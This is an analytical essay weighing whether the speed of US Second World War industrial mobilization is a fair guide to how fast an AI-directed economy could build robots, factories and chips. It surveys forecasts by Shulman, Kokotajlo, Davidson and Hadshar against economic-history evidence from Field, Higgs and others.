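# Does the speed of wartime industrial mobilization carry over to an industrial expansion directed by AI?

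## What the wartime record is asked to show about AI

Industrial mobilization means turning a country's factories, materials and workers over to war production. The classic case is the United States in the Second World War. American factories delivered 255 military aircraft in January 1940 and 9,086 in March 1944, the peak month. Britain also raised its arms output steeply, as did Germany and the Soviet Union while bombs or armies were destroying their plants.

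People who forecast the effects of advanced AI have recently turned to the wartime record to estimate how fast an economy directed by AI could build robots, chips and power plants. No such economy exists, so they use a precedent in which a large country tried to expand physical production as fast as it could. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years, describes a repeat of the wartime switch of car plants to weapons, this time with robots, "except faster because superintelligences are directing" the work. (A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person.) It is disputed whether the wartime record supports the claim that the switch would be faster.

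### Build time and the critical path

The dispute is mostly about build time, the time from the decision to build a plant or product line until it delivers usable output. A few trial units do not count as usable output. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, delivered 24 aircraft in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a section of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest of December 1945.

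Build time consists of organizational and physical delay. Organizational delay is time lost to deciding, designing, contracting, permitting, scheduling, or waiting for another firm to act. Physical delay is the time that processes such as curing concrete, cutting metal, installing and testing equipment, and shipping goods across oceans take even when people make every decision immediately. Waiting in a supplier's queue can be either kind. If the supplier could start today but hasn't, the wait is organizational. If its machines already run day and night, the wait is physical, because a decision can move one customer up the queue only by moving another down.

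Steps overlap, so the delays do not add up. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's total length, and shortening any other step saves nothing. Suppose a company decides to build a robot factory (the numbers are invented). Design takes three months. The company then spends four months on permits and contracts and eight on construction, so the building is ready at month 15. Meanwhile, it waits two months for a toolmaker to accept its order and twelve more for the toolmaker to make and ship the machines, which arrive at month 17. Installation then takes three months and testing two, so production starts at month 22.

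An AI system that obtained the permits overnight would not bring that date forward, because the company would still be waiting for its machines. If AI cut every organizational delay to zero, including design, the machines would arrive at month 12 and production would start at month 17. If the order instead waited ten months at the supplier and the machines took only four to make and ship, the project would still take 22 months. Without organizational delay, it would take 13, and the critical path would run through the building. An observer who knows only the total time cannot tell these two projects apart, and most of the wartime record consists of totals.

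### The American mobilization, 1940 to 1945

*Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the American effort into three stages. Rearmament ran from the mid-1930s to May 1940, driven by a naval building programme and, from 1938, French and British orders for aircraft. Expansion began when Germany attacked France and the Low Countries. President Roosevelt asked Congress for the capacity to make 50,000 aircraft a year, and the government began to pay for large plants that private firms built and ran. DuPont signed the contract for the first of these, a powder works, in July 1940, and Chrysler signed one for a tank arsenal in August. Total mobilization followed the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The government then rationed civilian goods and turned to conversion, which meant refitting existing factories to make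 different products.

Aircraft received the most attention and much of the money, alongside tanks, artillery, ammunition, warships and cargo ships. The official aircraft figures show how long the increase took.

| Year | Military aircraft delivered | Annual production multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2x |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5x |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8x |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1x |
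| 1945 (January to August) | 45,377 | |

The annual production multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so 3.2x means output more than tripled. The multiplier was highest in 1941, before the United States had entered the war and before most of the conversion to war production, when the industry was growing from a small base and filling orders from earlier years. Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, lengthened from about seven months in 1941 to more than six years in 1944. The 1944 figure partly reflects success, because by that summer the services could count on getting the aircraft they had asked for.

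Output fell short of the plan even after the country entered the war. In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year. Factories delivered the 47,675 aircraft in the table and 23,884 tanks, according to the War Production Board count reprinted in Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996). Gropman also reports that spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. This spending declined after the third quarter of 1942, and aircraft deliveries peaked about eighteen months after it did. Cancian and colleagues estimate that an aircraft took roughly two years to go from design to quantity production. They date the full equipping of American forces to late 1943 or early 1944, about three and a half years after Germany attacked France.

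Setting up the administration of wartime mobilization took as long as setting up the factories. Gropman traces the agencies from the War Resources Board of August 1939, through four successors, to the Office of War Mobilization of May 1943, which finally had the authority to settle disputes among the others. By then aircraft output was already above 7,000 a month.

### What AI direction would mean

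In an AI-directed expansion, AI systems would do the planning, design and management while people, and later robots, did the physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to master cognitive work before robots master manual work, so their first stage is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work on step-by-step instructions from AI systems. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI systems would watch the work, advise each worker in real time, and use the accumulated data to improve processes across whole factories. On a large project, they would track everyone's progress at once and adjust the plan accordingly.

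Robots would then take over more and more of the manual tasks, until a set of factories could make every part needed for more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar imagine many specialized machines that can together reproduce the whole set, rather than a single machine that copies itself.

The war is a much closer parallel to AI-directed human labour than to robot factories. In 1942 people poured the concrete and fitted the machines, as they would under AI direction. Wartime planners could recruit and train workers but could not manufacture them, as robot factories could. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, bases a forecast on that difference. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The doubling time stays well under two years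 even with construction lag, the delay between spending on new capital and that capital producing anything. Starting from today's economy, which has few robots, Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. The calculation uses no wartime data, so rejecting the wartime comparison does not refute it.

### The inference in four steps

Set out in full, the argument from the war to AI runs as follows.

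1. During the war the United States built plants and raised output far faster than in peacetime.
2. Particular causes produced that speed. There was a demand shock, a sudden rise in demand so large that money stopped limiting production. There was idle capacity, meaning plant and workers available but unused after the Depression, and there were existing factories to convert. Manufacturers got design freezes (decisions to stop changing a product so that tooling and mass production could go ahead), or as near to them as the services would allow. The government had state priority, the legal power to put chosen orders ahead of all others and to stop competing uses of materials and labour, which it exercised through schemes such as the Controlled Materials Plan. And managers worked under extreme urgency.
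3. An AI-directed expansion would have these causes behind it, or others at least as strong.
4. Therefore an AI-directed expansion would build robots, chips and power plants at wartime speed or faster.

The opening premise is well supported for output but less so for build time. Cancian and colleagues report that a Liberty ship, the standard wartime freighter, took 105 days from the laying of its keel to delivery in July 1942 and just over 50 in 1943. These figures are for ships built in existing yards and exclude the time to build the yard itself. A factory can also raise its output without any new plant by adding a night shift.

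The causes of the wartime growth in output all operated together, in one country and one war, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Gropman denies that there was a production "miracle". He attributes the arms output to conversion and government-funded construction, and says the growth looked larger than it was because it started from a depressed base. Other accounts give more weight to production methods. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, ranks new production techniques above every other factor in the rise of aircraft output.

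The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the same official history offers the best reason to take that premise seriously. The average workforce of the five leading airframe companies grew from 3,500 in late 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. The companies could not find or train managers and engineers at that pace, and the chapter quotes a study that lists the time needed to build up effective management among the main limits on the speed of the expansion. AI systems that could supply unlimited competent managers would therefore provide something the wartime companies badly lacked, but they would not provide an idle car plant or a law that gives one customer priority over another for steel. To reach the conclusion, a forecaster has to assume that abundant management can make up for whatever else is missing and, usually without saying so, that modern projects face no sources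 of delay that were absent in wartime.

### Three uses of the record

Writers on AI use the wartime figures in at least three ways, and evidence good enough for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding use of the wartime record is as proof that a speed is physically possible. One real instance is enough, and its causes hardly matter. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) conclude from the historical cases that fast growth in output is possible, but add that these cases do not identify which components or what factory capacity would limit robot production. The proof also covers only the kinds of things people actually built. A sixteenfold rise in aircraft deliveries, for example, is poor evidence that a firm could bring a chip plant into production in a year.

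A forecaster can take a growth rate from the wartime record, as Denain and Rivière do when they compare production multipliers before and after a demand shock, only if the old and new situations are alike in whatever drove the growth. The forecaster also has to choose which number to carry over, and the available numbers differ widely. Between 1940 and 1944 American aircraft output rose nearly 16 times by count and 45 times by weight, according to *The Production Record*. Weight rose more because the later aircraft were generally much larger, with trainers falling from almost half of deliveries in 1940 and 1941 to about 8 per cent in 1944. The economy as a whole grew far more slowly. Gropman puts the rise in gross national product between 1939 and 1944 at 52 per cent, a pace that would double an economy in a little over eight years. A country can multiply its output of bombers by giving up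 cars, but it cannot multiply all its output that way. A forecast about robots might reasonably start from the aircraft figures, but the war offers no precedent for a forecast that all physical production will double every year.

The wartime record can also serve as evidence of which delays people can remove. Annual totals are nearly useless for this purpose, as the two versions of the robot factory show. It requires histories of particular plants, with dates for each step. The implications for AI also depend on what it is compared with. If wartime managers removed most organizational delay, their success suggests that AI could do the same for an ordinary peacetime project, where much of that delay remains. It also suggests that AI would have little left to remove from a project already running at wartime speed.

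Three views of the inference follow from different judgements on these points:

- AI would beat wartime speed, because AI systems would plan and manage better than any wartime staff could and robots would later remove the limit on labour.
- Wartime speed came from conditions now missing, such as idle capacity, convertible factories, settled designs and a state that commanded industry, and better management cannot replace them.
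- A limited speed-up carries over, because strong demand and AI management would cut build times below today's peacetime norm until physical delays and scarce components set the pace.

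## The case that AI would beat wartime speed

The view that AI would beat wartime speed comes largely from Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has worked on forecasting advanced AI for more than a decade. He made the case in a June 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman pointed out that American industry converted to arms production over several years "without the aid of superhuman intelligence and management at every step". He sees the wartime expansion as what ordinary managers achieved, and expects better ones to do more.

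### A billion robots from the car industry

Shulman assumes that AI has already automated research and most office work, leaving skilled thinking abundant but manual labor scarce. Robots could do the manual work, but in 2023 manufacturers made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and some of the better ones cost about $50,000. Carmakers produced more than 60 million cars a year and took in over $2 trillion. Shulman therefore proposed converting car plants to make robots. He calculated that if the plants produced the same mass of robots as they now do of cars, they could make about a billion human-sized robots a year.

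Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) estimates how many humanoid robots car plants could make. The plants produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg, so if the plants produced only half as much mass in robots as in cars, they would make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. A reader objected that robot materials need perhaps twice as much processing per kilogram as car materials, and Todd accepted the correction, which still leaves more than 400 million robots a year. The estimate is good evidence about the industry's capacity to press, machine and assemble metal, but much weaker evidence about the supply of motors, joints and sensors, which carmakers do not produce in anything like those numbers.

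In Shulman's account, AI would at first direct human workers to do the physical labour, with untrained people following an AI coach through a smartphone on a headset. Even in an advanced factory, he argued, workers spend most of their paid time looking at things and deciding what to change. He supposed that hand movements make up about 10 per cent of the work people now do. If AI took over the rest, a rich country could expand its manual labour about tenfold by moving people out of offices.

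Coaching would also make each worker more productive. Average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000. Shulman thought raising everyone towards the rich-country level could multiply output five to ten times, "on a naive view" that ignores the delay in building new tools for the workers. That delay matters a great deal here because it is part of the time an industrial expansion would take.

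Shulman expected AI-directed people and converted plants to produce, in under a year, enough robots to do more physical work than all humans combined. Those robots would then build more robots, and their number would double every few months. Doubling the whole industrial stock in one year would raise the capital cost per robot roughly tenfold, because a factory whose cost a company might now spread over ten years would have to earn most of its return in that one year. Shulman expected mass production, better designs and the disappearance of wages to save enough to offset the rise.

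This is a reasonable argument that very fast doubling would be profitable. The argument carefully separates financial payback from physical replication, but its estimate of replication time still depends on prices. A factory that would repay its cost in twelve months may take twenty-four to build. Todd says Tesla needs about two years to build one of its large car plants.

### Todd, Kokotajlo and the fivefold guess

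Todd credited the general idea to Shulman and tried to estimate how long the expansion would take. In January 2025 manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, at about $100,000 each. Todd thought that converted car plants could raise output to a billion a year, perhaps in under five years, and that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in history. Without converted car plants, manufacturers would need about 17 years to reach a billion a year, even if they doubled output annually.

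In a LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated how fast robot production could grow with and without superintelligence. Without it, but with people treating robots as the key to winning a second world war, he guessed that output would rise tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years. He based this on a brief look at figures for combat aircraft, which suggested to him that output had risen tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. If superintelligences directed every step and governments waived red tape, he expected robot output to reach a billion a year within about one year.

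"Five times faster" means the same growth takes a fifth of the time. If AI had sped up wartime mobilization by that factor, an aircraft would have gone from design to quantity production in about five months instead of two years, and the sixteenfold rise in American deliveries between 1940 and 1944 would have taken less than ten months.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's argument is the tenfold annual growth rate to which he applied a fivefold speed-up. Output would have to rise tenfold every year to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. Under the pattern he described, with two tenfold years followed by annual doubling, that growth would take about twelve years. The official count of all military aircraft never rose more than 3.2x in a year. At that rate, robot output would grow from 10,000 to about 3.4 million a year in five years. A fivefold speed-up would fit that growth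 into one year, but output would still be 3.4 million rather than a billion.

Todd acknowledged that a tenfold rise every year for five years "sounds like a lot" and that the wartime planners had not quite achieved it. Todd also conceded that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war, which could make a robot build-out slower, but expected early profit margins of 90 to 99 per cent to attract enormous investment. Todd still found a further fivefold gain from superintelligence plausible.

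Kokotajlo can fairly answer that growth multipliers mean little when a large industry changes products. A car plant that switches to tanks goes from making none to making thousands, and we can't infer its capacity from the few tanks somebody built by hand the year before. But if he answers this way, he can no longer use the wartime growth rate as evidence for the billion robots. He is left with the tonnage calculation, which assumes that car plants can switch to robots quickly.

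In his comment, Kokotajlo also gave reasons for the fivefold gain. He argued that a superintelligence would need far less practice than a company does to learn how to make something. He imagined giving it two decades of data from Tesla, Ford, SpaceX and others, along with blueprints of current robots. Within a week it would plan how to refit existing factories to make a million slightly better robots a year, and people would carry out the plan in six months. He also pointed to SpaceX, which seemed to him to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin despite whatever bottlenecks the space industry has. SpaceX did this under Elon Musk, who, unlike an AI, cannot copy himself.

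### The figure in *AI 2027*

Three months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues used the same multiple in an appendix to *AI 2027*. In their scenario, a million superintelligences direct the conversion of industry, which goes about five times faster than in the Second World War. They call this "a reasonable guess" that takes bottlenecks into account, but say they are very uncertain. Construction takes place in special economic zones, where governments have set aside the usual rules, and continues until the robot economy in the zones is as large as the human one.

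For the stage after conversion, they offer a calculation based on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. By comparing its floor area with that of the Empire State Building, they estimate that the factory weighs well under a million tons. It therefore produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and perhaps a fully robotic economy could copy itself as quickly. But the factory relies on steelworks, parts suppliers and mines whose weight the calculation leaves out, and a ton of cars is much easier to make than a ton of machine tools.

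Kokotajlo explained the multiple in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI. The team started from how fast economies had changed when political will was strong, as in the war, and then asked how much better than people a superintelligence would be at managing the change. In many skills, the best people far outperform those at the 90th percentile, who clearly outperform the average. Kokotajlo took this to mean that human ability is not close to any natural limit. He reasoned that if Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Those two doublings give a factor of four, and the team guessed "maybe five". Kokotajlo said they had no actual data on the skill in question.

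The argument shows that average managers leave room for improvement, but not how much room is left above the best ones, since managers could vary widely even if the top performer is already close to the limit. It also compares companies in peacetime. Some of SpaceX's lead may come from urgency and a willingness to skip procedure, which wartime managers already had, so applying the whole lead to wartime speed would count those advantages twice. The spread of managerial talent doesn't show whether the physical steps of a project could run in a fifth of the time.

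The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow human adjustment would hold things back. Kokotajlo answered "Enormously," and said this was why the change takes a whole year in the story. He suggested that the wartime comparison already allows for such friction, because the war economies faced it too. He also cited Ukraine, which he roughly recalled going from perhaps a few hundred drones a year at the start of the Russian invasion to several million. If these figures are approximately right, drone output grew far faster than American aircraft output ever did. But small drones are far simpler to make than bombers or humanoid robots, so the example best supports rapid growth in the output of the simplest machines.

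### Who would waive the rules

Both the LessWrong comment and *AI 2027* assume that governments will remove regulatory obstacles. In 2024, Shulman gave a reason to expect this in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) He argued that a single willing government would be enough to start the expansion. If the United States refused to allow the construction, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could permit it and multiply its income a hundredfold. Other governments would see the profits, and perhaps the military advantage, and relax their own rules. Cheap AI lawyers and officials would speed up the remaining paperwork.

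Competition between governments might produce permission to build without a war, which is a serious answer to the objection that no modern democracy would behave as the United States did in 1942. However, wartime governments supplied more than permission. A small state that welcomes robot factories can waive its own planning laws, but it cannot tell a foreign toolmaker whose order to fill first.

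In 2026 the advocates have kept their broad picture but moved some of the dates. Kokotajlo argued in July, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), that superintelligence is probably only a few years away. In *AI 2040*, a new scenario from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. A later arrival would postpone the robot build-out, but it gives no reason to expect a slower one once it began.

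### Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate

The fivefold figure is a guess about management as a whole. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar tried to use measurements to estimate how much AI-directed human labour could raise physical output before robots take over. They multiplied three factors.

The first is better workers, for which they allow a doubling of output per worker. One study of mostly manual jobs implies that a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average, and another implies 1.9 times. If output follows a normal distribution, about one worker in 740 is that good. AI coaching would bring everyone close to this level.

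Davidson and Hadshar attribute a factor of three to better-run firms. They calculate from three papers on differences between companies that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as the average. They then allow another doubling for people who move into manual work once AI has taken over their office jobs. The product of all their factors is twelve, which they round to about ten.

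A tenfold increase in physical output would far exceed the wartime growth of the American economy as a whole, which expanded by only about half. But the tenfold figure describes a one-time increase over an unspecified period. If the increase took one year, it would be much faster than wartime growth. Spread over five years, it would average about 1.6x a year, slower than aircraft output grew in 1943.

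Robots would speed up growth further. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that self-replicating robots would initially take roughly a year to double in number, though at one point their appendix says roughly a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. In 2026 Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed the case for doubling times of a week, and the limits that natural resources might set, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, on the podcast of their research organisation, Forethought. Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's original note had already thought its estimates too slow. They expected a superintelligence to go directly to biological or molecular machines, which would make the war of little use as a comparison.

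### Can better direction close the productivity gaps?

Davidson and Hadshar's method assumes that AI could close the gap between average and excellent performance by giving better instructions. This is plausible for some of the gap. A good worker knows which job to do next, how to set up a machine and when a part looks wrong, and an AI system with a camera could pass all of this on immediately. It could not pass on strength or manual skill, so a novice welder with perfect instructions would still make poor welds for a while. Coaching should help novices most, which is encouraging for a rapid expansion because most of the workforce would be new.

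The size of the gap is also disputed. David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar had assumed a normal distribution, when the best workers might be many times better than average. Todd replied that studies of output usually find something close to normal, with much longer tails only in relatively elite knowledge work. He added that these studies may miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale. Todd's answer seems better for building and factory work, because there is a limit to how fast a bricklayer or a machine operator can work.

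Another reader pointed out that the comparison holds only for people doing similar tasks. A surgeon in a rich country may be more than a thousand times as productive as a farmhand in a poor one, but a headset wouldn't enable the farmhand to do the surgeon's job. This objection weakens Shulman's comparison of world incomes more than it weakens Davidson and Hadshar's studies, which look at people within the same firm. Much of the income gap between countries comes from machinery, roads and reliable electricity, which somebody would have to build.

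The factor of three for firms deserves the most suspicion, because productive companies often have newer equipment as well as better managers. Davidson and Hadshar say this is why they moved firms up by two standard deviations, rather than the three they used for workers. That allowance is sensible, but they chose it rather than measuring it. Trials that improved some firms' management without changing their machines would be far more informative than the spread between firms.

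The first two factors also overlap. If leading firms owe part of their advantage to better-trained workers, multiplying the gain from raising every worker's skill by the full gap between firms counts that part twice. Even without a correction for overlap, the lowest figures in Davidson and Hadshar's own sources multiply to about 2.7 (1.6 times 1.7), whereas they use six. A two- to fourfold gain from better direction looks easier to defend, unless AI finds methods well beyond those of today's best firms. Davidson and Hadshar allow for that possibility, but nobody has evidence yet on how large the extra gain would be.

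The extra workers would also need machines to work with. In a standard growth model where labour accounts for 60 per cent of output, twice as many workers using the same machines produce about 1.5 times as much. Night shifts would raise that figure where machines now sit idle at night. One commenter doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers might prefer unemployment or a basic income to working on a building site. For a single favoured industry, however, a doubling is small compared with the almost thirtyfold growth of the wartime airframe companies' workforce.

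Higher output per worker shortens build time only where labour limits the pace. The invented robot factory described earlier needed 22 months. If AI direction tripled the speed of everyone who constructs the building, makes the machines or installs them, construction would fall from eight months to under three, the toolmaker's work from twelve months to four, and installation from three months to one. If design, permits, the wait for the toolmaker and testing still took as long as before, production would start in month 13, making the project about 1.7 times faster. A fivefold speedup would require the factory to be running in under four and a half months, but design and testing alone take five.

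## The case that wartime speed came from conditions now missing

Shulman, Todd and Kokotajlo treat the wartime expansion as a slower version of what AI could achieve. A sceptic can reply that it was a different kind of expansion. For a few years the United States changed what it made, largely by making less for civilians. No country during the war did what the robot economy in these forecasts would have to do, which is to enlarge its whole stock of factories and machines, use the larger stock to enlarge it again, and keep going for years.

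### Reallocation and compounding growth

Suppose an economy makes 100 units of goods a year (the numbers are again invented). Its output could change over four years in either of these ways:

- Reallocation: arms output runs 2, 10, 40, 40 while civilian output runs 98, 90, 60, 60.
- Compounding: total output runs 100, 200, 400, 800.

Reallocation looks faster at first, with arms output growing 5x and then 4x while the compounding economy doubles each year. Arms growth then stops because people need most of the remaining civilian goods, and total output ends at its starting level. In the compounding economy, each year's growth supplies machines for the next year's, so output can keep doubling until materials, energy or something else runs short.

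American aircraft deliveries were much more like the first case, with a multiplier that fell every year. Alexander Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, dates the peak of the whole economic effort to November 1943 in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025).

Total output did rise during the war, partly because the Depression had left so much slack. People also worked more, partly because factories took on teenagers and pensioners, which a country can do only once. The average manufacturing week lengthened from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944, and the share of people aged 14 and over in civilian jobs rose from 47.6 to 57.9 per cent, according to the economic historian Robert Higgs in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992).

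Compounding depends on how fast the capital stock grows, which can be roughly estimated from Field's figures. He estimates that government-owned plant and equipment equalled about 8 per cent of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 per cent in 1944. If private capital held steady, the total grew by 39 per cent in three years, a doubling time of a little over six years. Binder forecasts a doubling time of about one year for a fully automated economy. Some wartime industries expanded their plant much faster than the average, but they used machinery and metal supplied by the rest of the economy.

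This is a strong objection to using wartime growth rates for a self-expanding robot economy, but it doesn't show that such an economy is impossible. Growth didn't compound in 1944 partly because a bomber can't help build another bomber, whereas a robot might help build another robot. The war is a fair comparison for the first stage of Shulman's forecast, in which car plants switch to making robots, because that stage is also a reallocation. For the later doublings, forecasters have to rely on calculations like Binder's.

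### How much did the war economy grow?

Higgs doubts that Americans enjoyed a wartime boom. Official statistics value each good at its price and correct for inflation, but during the war the government controlled prices, banned the production of some civilian goods and bought all the weapons. Higgs therefore compared several estimates of real gross national product and calculated one that leaves out military spending, reasoning that weapons neither satisfy consumers nor produce anything later.

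| Real gross national product (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 version | 126.9 | 178.1 | 192.7 | 153.1 |
| Simon Kuznets, 1952 version | 121.8 | 132.5 | 135.8 | 151.0 |
| Higgs, without military spending | 119.4 | 102.2 | 105.4 | 144.8 |

Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, lowered the official figures because he thought the government had overpaid for some kinds of war production. He also left out the pay and upkeep of the armed forces. Gropman's figure of 52 per cent growth lies between Kuznets's estimate and the Commerce Department's.

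Higgs's series is better evidence of what the war left for the rest of the economy than of how fast factories can make a product that a government badly wants. By his count, defence work and military service took 1.8 per cent of the labour force in fiscal 1940 and about 40 per cent in 1944. He deflated consumer spending with a price index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who thought official figures understated wartime inflation, and found that consumption per person fell by more than 6 per cent between 1941 and 1943. Real private investment fell by 64 per cent over the same two years. Higgs calls this "guns displacing both butter and churns". The fall in investment, the churns, matters most here because an economy that stops buying productive equipment gives up future growth.

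The government did invest heavily. In *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (2004), Higgs uses the national accounts to put net government investment in 1942–45 at $99.4 billion and net private investment at minus $6.2 billion. He argues that most of this government investment had little or no value beyond winning the war. In his earlier article, he accepts that some of the equipment later served civilian production, so a fully corrected series would be somewhat higher than his. He also grants that the command economy "worked", in that it delivered the weapons the authorities demanded.

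### Did wartime factories become more efficient?

Field examined total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. He calculated its growth in manufacturing as

output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth.

Field estimates that manufacturing output relative to labour and capital combined fell by 1.40 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, or about 9 per cent in total, after rising by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. He measured output as manufacturers' value added, adjusted with consumer price indexes, and calculated labour from the number of full-time workers and their weekly hours. His measure of capital, which includes both government and private plants, grew by 6.75 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. Output per hour hardly grew, although workers had far more equipment for each hour of work.

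Field compares 1941 with 1948 because he regards both as peacetime years, when prices are more trustworthy. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government had done barely 5 per cent of the real defence spending it would do between 1940 and the end of the war. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), his estimates for the war itself are much worse, with productivity falling by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, or almost a fifth in total. He blames sudden changes in what factories made, along with the shortages, hoarding and stop-start production that set in from 1942.

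The famous gains on particular products do not necessarily contradict this. By the end of the war, Cancian and colleagues report, shipyards were delivering Liberty ships 40 days after laying the keel. Field explains how both can be true with a simplified story about two bombers. A factory makes B-24s at a falling cost per aircraft, stops, changes its machine tools, and starts on the newer B-29, which is expensive at first and then also gets cheaper. Costs fall almost the whole time, yet the factory may be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning.

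Whether efficiency in building heavy bombers fell depends on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much and had a longer range, a larger payload and a pressurized cabin. If it was worth three B-24s, there was no inflation in heavy bomber prices and efficiency held up, but if it was worth only two, efficiency fell. No market set the bombers' relative value, and wartime officials at the Commerce Department assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field's use of consumer price indexes assumes that munitions prices moved with consumer prices, which is a shaky assumption for 1944, when munitions made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids much of this problem, but it combines the effects of the war with those of three years of recovery.

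Field's *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2017) summarizes the economist Robert Gordon's more favourable view, that mobilization laid the foundations for postwar growth in output and productivity. People who hold this view rely mainly on learning by doing, citing the fall in a product's unit cost as a factory makes more of it. They can also point to government-built plants. In 1969 Gordon argued that statistics on private investment had missed $45 billion of capital, but Field uses Gordon's figures on government-owned plant to reach the opposite conclusion about mobilization's effect on postwar growth.

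Gordon remains unconvinced by Field. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff writes that he was raised on the story of a production miracle, but he calls Field's book persuasive in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, his introduction to a symposium on it. Field also gets some support from a 1998 study by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro, which combined data from the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan military build-ups. By Field's account, it found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after each jump in spending.

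If Field is right, the wartime output came from extra labour and capital rather than exceptional efficiency. A forecaster then can't attribute the wartime rate to good management and scale it up for better management. But Shulman could still welcome the finding, because factories that lost so much to hoarding and stoppages left plenty for a better planner to fix. Field's other main claim, that wartime learning faded because the country stopped making the products, would not apply to robots if factories kept making them.

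### Could the United States do it again?

Defence analysts also doubt that the 1940s could recur. Cancian and colleagues used production rates from Pentagon budget documents to calculate how long manufacturers would need to replace the country's existing stock of major weapons. The average was 13.8 years at normal rates and 8.4 years at surge rates, the fastest possible on existing production lines, so surge production was only about 1.6 times as fast. Replacement times had also lengthened since 1999. Noah Robertson's *The Pentagon wants industry to transform again to meet demand. Can it?* (*Defense News*, 2024) describes an industry that had become too small to surge, thirty years after the Pentagon judged it too large to sustain.

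These figures show how little spare capacity the arms industry has. They are a much weaker guide to what the country could build in three years, because the calculation leaves out new plants and conversion. The same method applied to 1940, when American factories delivered 331 tanks, would not have predicted the 88,000 they delivered by the end of 1945. Cancian and colleagues also found that trucks and other systems with civilian counterparts were quicker to replace than purely military ones, which is mildly encouraging for robot production.

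Cancian and colleagues' account of the First World War is stronger evidence against the idea that urgency and money are enough. The United States entered that war in April 1917, and by July it had a central board to set industrial priorities. That month a joint Army and Navy board recommended building 22,000 aircraft within a year. When the fighting stopped sixteen months later, manufacturers had built 11,754. They had finished only 64 tanks, though the total reached 799 by the end of March 1919. Artillery typically took 12 to 18 months to go from first order to quantity production, so American troops fought largely with French and British equipment. Early rearmament gave the country a head start in the Second World War, but Cancian and colleagues think a future war would probably come without the warning that allowed this.

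*The Two-Front Illusion*, an essay excerpted on the website Hot Air, argues more broadly that wartime capacity depended on an industrial structure, legal regime and transport system that no longer exist. It contrasts the machine shops that once clustered around American assembly plants with today's suppliers, some of which the Pentagon cannot identify. The contrast is real, but the essay exaggerates it by claiming that wartime designs reached production in months, when aircraft took about two years.

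### Robots that worked and spread slowly

Sceptics also draw on experience with recent robots. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, is a debate between Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They discussed when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems with their own mines, factories and robots could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

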